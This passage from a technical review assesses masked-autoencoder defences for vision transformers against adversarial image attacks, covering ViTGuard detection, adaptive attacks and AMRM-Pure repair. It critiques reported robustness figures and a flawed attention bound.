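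Adding a loss that compared image features as well as pixels gave some support to this explanation, raising accuracy under one-level PGD from 1.9% to 9.3%. Fine-tuning may also contribute, because the attack disturbed the masked autoencoder more than BEiT or PeCo only in the last three layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that these layers change most during fine-tuning, and note that researchers often fine-tune the pre-trained layers of masked autoencoders with larger learning rates than those of BEiT and PeCo.

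### Filling the high frequencies in advance

Huang and colleagues tried to leave the attacker less room by adding their own pattern to the medium and high frequencies of each image. They sorted the training images into 1,000 clusters by their encoder features and learned one pattern, or prompt, for each cluster. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence finds the nearest cluster and computes

$$x_p = \text{IFFT}\big(\text{FFT}(x) + m \cdot p(x)\big)$$

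FFT is the Fourier transform and IFFT its inverse, $p(x)$ is the cluster's prompt, and $m$ removes the prompt's low frequencies. The classifier scores both $x$ and $x_p$, and the defence adds the two sets of scores. The next table shows accuracy in percent, with a one-level budget for PGD and AutoAttack.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
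| The same prompt for every image | 78.3 | 35.2 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| One prompt per cluster | 82.7 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 15.9 |
| One prompt per cluster, with a differentiable choice | 82.7 | 53.8 | 68.6 | 14.0 |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, but its accuracy is 69.3% under PGD and only 15.9% under AutoAttack. A gap this large suggests gradient masking. The choice of the nearest cluster has no usable gradient, so PGD cannot deliberately change that choice. Huang and colleagues made the choice differentiable and argued that the remaining accuracy ruled out gradient masking. But accuracy under PGD fell by 15.5 points in that test, and AutoAttack still fooled the model on most of the images where PGD had failed.

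The choice of cluster may work as a second classifier. Huang and colleagues trained each prompt with the labels of the images in its cluster, so a prompt can push the model towards the classes common in that cluster. That would explain why a separate prompt for each cluster did much better than a single shared one. An adaptive attack should therefore first try to move the image to the wrong cluster.

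For a model without adversarial training, 15.9% is still an improvement over zero. The adversarially trained ViT-B of Xu and colleagues should keep far more, roughly 57%, under one-level changes, though it classifies only 76.3% of clean images correctly.

Huang and colleagues also pre-trained a masked autoencoder on attacked images, much as MIMIR does, but fine-tuned it without attacks. Its accuracy was 8.4% under one-level PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. This agrees with the MIMIR experiments, in which nearly all the robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning.

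### Robust to blur, fragile to attack

When Shrivastava and colleagues call the masked autoencoder's features robust, they mean robust to ordinary damage. They fine-tuned a ViT-B and tested it on ten ImageNet classes with 50 images each. Accuracy was 89.8% under the mildest blur and 80.8% under the strongest, which reduced the peak signal-to-noise ratio to 20 decibels. The mean squared error at that ratio is more than 600 times what it would be if every pixel changed by one level. Accuracy was still 60.8% when they hid the 90% of patches that received the most attention.

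They ran no gradient attacks, so their results do not conflict with the 1.9% that Huang and colleagues measured on the same type of model. The average patch vectors of clean and blurred images had a cosine similarity of 0.79 even at the strongest blur, but this is weak evidence about the changes that PGD would find.

### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and use the autoencoder to reject suspicious images. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, trained masked autoencoders on clean images only. For each incoming image $x$, their detector hides half the patches at random, fills them in and keeps the other half:

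$$x' = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \text{MAE}(m \odot x)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for visible patches and 0 for hidden ones. The detector then passes $x$ and $x'$ through the classifier and compares them at one layer $l$:

$$d_{\text{attn}} = \|a_l(x) - a_l(x')\|_2, \qquad d_{\text{cls}} = \|c_l(x) - c_l(x')\|_2$$

Here $a_l$ is the CLS token's row of the attention rollout up to layer $l$, and $c_l$ is the CLS vector at that layer. The detector rejects the image if either distance exceeds its threshold. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds to reject 1% or 5% of normal images. They chose the layer using FGSM images, so the method depends slightly on a known attack. This gave the last layer for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the second layer for Tiny ImageNet.

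The method works if rebuilding half the patches barely changes a normal image's meaning but breaks up an attacker's coordinated pattern. The CLS vector should then change a lot when the image has been attacked. Comparing CLS vectors is more effective than comparing pixels. On Tiny ImageNet, CLS vectors ranked a random Carlini–Wagner image as more suspicious than a normal one 99% of the time, compared with 63% for pixel reconstruction error.

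The table gives the share of successful attacks that the combined detector caught on a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. The first figure in each cell is for a false alarm rate of 1% and the second for 5%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.6 / 99.7 | 89.8 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 83.0 / 98.0 | 93.5 / 99.8 | 86.7 / 96.4 |
| Transfer from a ResNet-18 | 87.0 / 98.8 | 92.5 / 99.8 | 43.2 / 86.8 |
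| Patch-Fool, four patches | 99.7 / 100 | 99.7 / 99.9 | 93.4 / 97.3 |

Detection was sometimes much worse on a model with 32-pixel patches. With that model, the detector caught only 12.9% of the transfer attacks on Tiny ImageNet at a 1% false alarm rate, and 46.2% at 5%.

False alarms matter if attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95.6% of attacks with 1% false alarms, fewer than one in ten rejected images is an attack. The detector also gives no correct label for the images it rejects. It is fast, though, and its reconstruction takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 for the classifier.

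PGD and the transfer attack changed colour values by up to 0.03 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.06 on Tiny ImageNet, or about 8 and 15 levels. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an L2 norm of 1.37. If Sun and colleagues measured this on the enlarged 224 × 224 images and on the 0–1 scale, it is slightly less than the 1.52 that results from changing every colour value by one level. On both CIFAR datasets, the attention comparison did worse against the Carlini–Wagner attack than against any other, while the CLS comparison still worked well. This fits the earlier evidence that faint perturbations can change the label without changing attention much.

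For attacks that change pixels by only one level, whether the detector works could depend on the choice of layer. An attack that changes the label must change the final CLS vector, so there is a difference to detect at the last layer. In the second layer, the disturbance may still be small compared with ordinary reconstruction errors. Sun and colleagues chose the second layer for Tiny ImageNet using attacks of 15 levels, and it might be a poor choice for attacks of one level.

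### An adaptive attack on the detector

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the classifier, the autoencoder and both comparisons. The attack adds the two distances to the Carlini–Wagner loss and sums them over all layers:

$$\min \; J_{\text{CW}} + \beta_{\text{attn}} \sum_l d_{\text{attn}}^{(l)} + \beta_{\text{cls}} \sum_l d_{\text{cls}}^{(l)}$$

They tuned each weight β over values from 0.00001 to 1,000, with the other set to zero. The next table shows the share of images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

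| Data | No detector | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.8% | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 42.4% | 11.6% | 5.6% |

The ViTGuard paper concludes that adaptive attacks fail to compromise its detector, but the adaptive attack it tested was weak. The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the undefended classifier on nearly every image, while the adaptive version fooled it on only about half. On Tiny ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 13.3% of ordinary attacks passed the detector, compared with 11.6% of adaptive ones, assuming both figures concern the same model. An attacker can always turn the adaptive attack into the ordinary one by setting both of its weights to zero, so a well-tuned adaptive attack should do at least as well.

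Sun and colleagues say that the random masks make attacks harder. They do not report a test with EOT, a method for attacking randomised defences, so their reported detection rates against an attacker who knows the defence are probably too high.

### How attacks change attention in the autoencoder

Dou and colleagues use the autoencoder to repair the image. Their method, AMRM-Pure, relies on attention matrix variation, the size of the difference between the attention maps of the clean and the attacked image:

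$$\text{AMV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|A_{\text{adv},i} - A_i\|_2$$

These maps come from the autoencoder's decoder and determine how much each visible patch contributes to a hidden one. In one example, the decoder filled in a hole in a roll of tape mainly from a similar hole and the surrounding patches. When the image was attacked, it instead used distant patches with different colours and shapes.

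Dou and colleagues measured the variation on 150 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using AutoAttack and hiding half the patches. The variation had risen sharply by the time the perturbation reached 0.01, about 2.5 levels. It then climbed slowly towards a ceiling, which exists because the softmax makes each row of weights add up to one. Reconstruction error followed the same pattern. They repeated the test on MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also hides and rebuilds patches, and saw a sharp rise at a perturbation of only one level.

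This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that attention maps in DeiT-S kept most of their shape at about 50 decibels. But the two studies measured different networks in different ways. Two maps can differ a lot and still be highly correlated, and a decoder that fills in missing patches may react differently from a classifier. Dou and colleagues also give no figures for random noise of the same size, so it is unclear from their curves how much of the rise is specific to attacks.

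### The lower bounds

Dou and colleagues support these measurements with a theorem that claims a minimum change in attention. For one query $q$ and one key $k$, it has the form

$$\|A_{\text{adv}} - A\| \geq \gamma\,\big\|\big[(Y - Bq)^{\top} W_Q + (Y - Bk)^{\top} W_K\big]\,\delta\big\|, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{m}\,e^{-(\|q\|^2+\|k\|^2)/2}$$

where δ is the change in the layer's input, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. $B$ and $Y$ are sums over $m$ random vectors $\omega_i$:

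$$B = \sum_i e^{\omega_i^{\top}(q+k)}, \qquad Y = \sum_i e^{\omega_i^{\top}(q+k)}\,\omega_i$$

The factor γ is exponentially small. If $q$ and $k$ each have 64 entries of size 1, it is about 10⁻²⁸ even before the division by $m$. The bound can still be useful, because $B$ can be exponentially large. The average of $B$ is $m\,e^{\|q+k\|^2/2}$, which cancels γ exactly when $q$ and $k$ are at right angles. But that average depends on extremely rare random vectors. With 1,000 random vectors, $B$ is usually more than ten orders of magnitude below its average, and the minimum change in attention that the theorem guarantees is then practically zero.

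With unlimited random vectors the small factor disappears, and the right-hand side becomes

$$e^{q \cdot k}\,\big|k \cdot \Delta q + q \cdot \Delta k\big|$$

where Δq and Δk are the changes in the query and the key. This is just the approximate change in one exponential before the softmax divides by the sum of the row. Leaving out the division makes the inequality false in general. If every score in a row rises by 0.2, each exponential grows by 22%, but the attention weights stay the same. The proof misses this because it replaces the softmax with an approximation and changes "approximately equal" to "at least" in its last step.

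A second theorem connects attention to the reconstruction loss. Under this theorem, the loss on an attacked image is at least half the clean loss, plus a multiple of the squared attention variation, minus a constant. If that were true with known constants, a low loss would guarantee a small variation, which the repair needs. But the proof uses an upper bound on the overall change in attention where it needs a lower bound. An experiment gives better support for the connection. When Dou and colleagues repaired 100 attacked images from each dataset, the loss and the variation fell together.

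### Repair by gradient steps

The clean attention maps are unknown when an attacked image arrives, so AMRM-Pure lowers the reconstruction loss instead:

$$x^{s} = \text{clip}\Big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\big)\Big)$$

This method uses PGD as a defence. Each step changes the colour values to make the hidden patches easier to predict from the visible ones, and clipping limits the total change. On CIFAR-10, the method takes 150 steps with an ordinary masked autoencoder and 25 with MaskDiT.

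An image can have a low reconstruction loss without being close to the original. A plain grey square, for example, is easier to rebuild than a photograph, so the repair can also remove real detail. On ImageNet, the masked autoencoder version classified 67.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 77.5% for DiffPure in the same test.

Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned both autoencoders on attacks computed against the autoencoder and classifier together, using the classification loss. These variants therefore combine repair with a form of adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to eight levels, with a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, as the classifier. PGD ran for 200 steps with 20 random draws per step.

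| Autoencoder used for repair | Clean | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 88.57 | 40.53 | 40.65 | 78.89 |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | 90.09 | 45.15 | 47.15 | 80.17 |
| MaskDiT | 92.03 | 50.57 | 64.97 | 83.44 |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.11 | 62.13 | 75.83 | 85.41 |

The repair steps themselves add some robustness. When Dou and colleagues used the same MaskDiT to add noise and remove it, as DiffPure does, accuracy under PGD was 42.99%, compared with 50.57% with the repair steps.

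### What the gap between attacks means

The strongest variant has 75.83% accuracy under AutoAttack and 62.13% under PGD with EOT, so its robust accuracy is at most 62.13%. The gap is about 14 points for both MaskDiT versions but two points or less for the ordinary masked autoencoders, so it seems to come from the diffusion model, likely from its randomness. When Dou and colleagues combined AutoAttack with EOT in a test with an L2 limit and a larger classifier, the gap for the strongest variant was four points.

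Whether AMRM-Pure beats adversarial training depends on this choice of attack. Dou and colleagues compare the two using AutoAttack, which is reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks but too weak to test AMRM-Pure. The next table compares the strongest AMRM-Pure variant with the best adversarially trained network they list, by Wang and colleagues (2023), when pixel values can change by up to eight levels. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

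| Data | AMRM-Pure, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, PGD with EOT | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.83 | 62.13 | 63.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.13 | 29.91 | 35.65 |
| SVHN | 66.12 | 55.90 | 61.85 |

Under the stronger attack, AMRM-Pure loses its lead on all three datasets. The difference on CIFAR-10 is within sampling error, because accuracy measured on 512 images has a standard error of about two points. AMRM-Pure still has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and needed no extra training images, while the adversarially trained networks used a million.

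Even 62.13% may be too high. Each repair step uses the sign of a gradient, and the sign function is flat except at zero, so the exact derivative through the step is the same as if there were no repair. BPDA uses the same derivative, yet the ordinary masked autoencoder version kept 78.89% accuracy under BPDA and only 40.53% under PGD. The two attacks must therefore have differed in some other way, but the paper does not explain how PGD handled the sign. An attacker could replace the sign with a smooth function when computing gradients, which might reduce accuracy further.

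Dou and colleagues also designed an attack that searches for misclassified images with low reconstruction loss. Accuracy stayed above 87% in the settings with the largest weight on misclassification or the largest steps, and they conclude that causing misclassification conflicts with keeping the loss low. But their PGD attack was much stronger, so this result is weak evidence of how well the defence resists an attacker who knows about it.

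### From convolutional networks to transformers at one level

The main classifiers in these tests were convolutional, and the results depend on the classifier. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the strongest variant with a WideResNet-28-10. When they used it with a ResNet-50 instead, accuracy under PGD fell from 62.13% to 54.22%. A vision transformer differs more from either network than the two differ from each other. In the 2021 tests, simple filters undid most attacks on a ResNet but far fewer on a plain ViT-B/16. Good results on convolutional networks are therefore weak evidence for transformers.

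On ImageNet, the strongest variant kept 36.87% accuracy with a ResNet-101 under four-level changes, again on 512 images. If that attack was close to the strongest possible, accuracy with the same classifier under one-level changes would be at least about 37%. The other ImageNet test limited the L2 norm of the change to 0.5, a third of the norm of a full one-level change, so it gives no minimum for one-level accuracy. The only one-level experiment, on MaskDiT, measured attention and reconstruction loss but not accuracy.

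A one-level attack gives the repair less to remove, but the repair still changes a clean image as much as before unless the defender tightens the limit on those changes. A tighter limit should preserve more of the photograph, and would also make the repair faster if fewer steps were enough. At its published settings on ImageNet, the strongest variant takes about three quarters as long as DiffPure.
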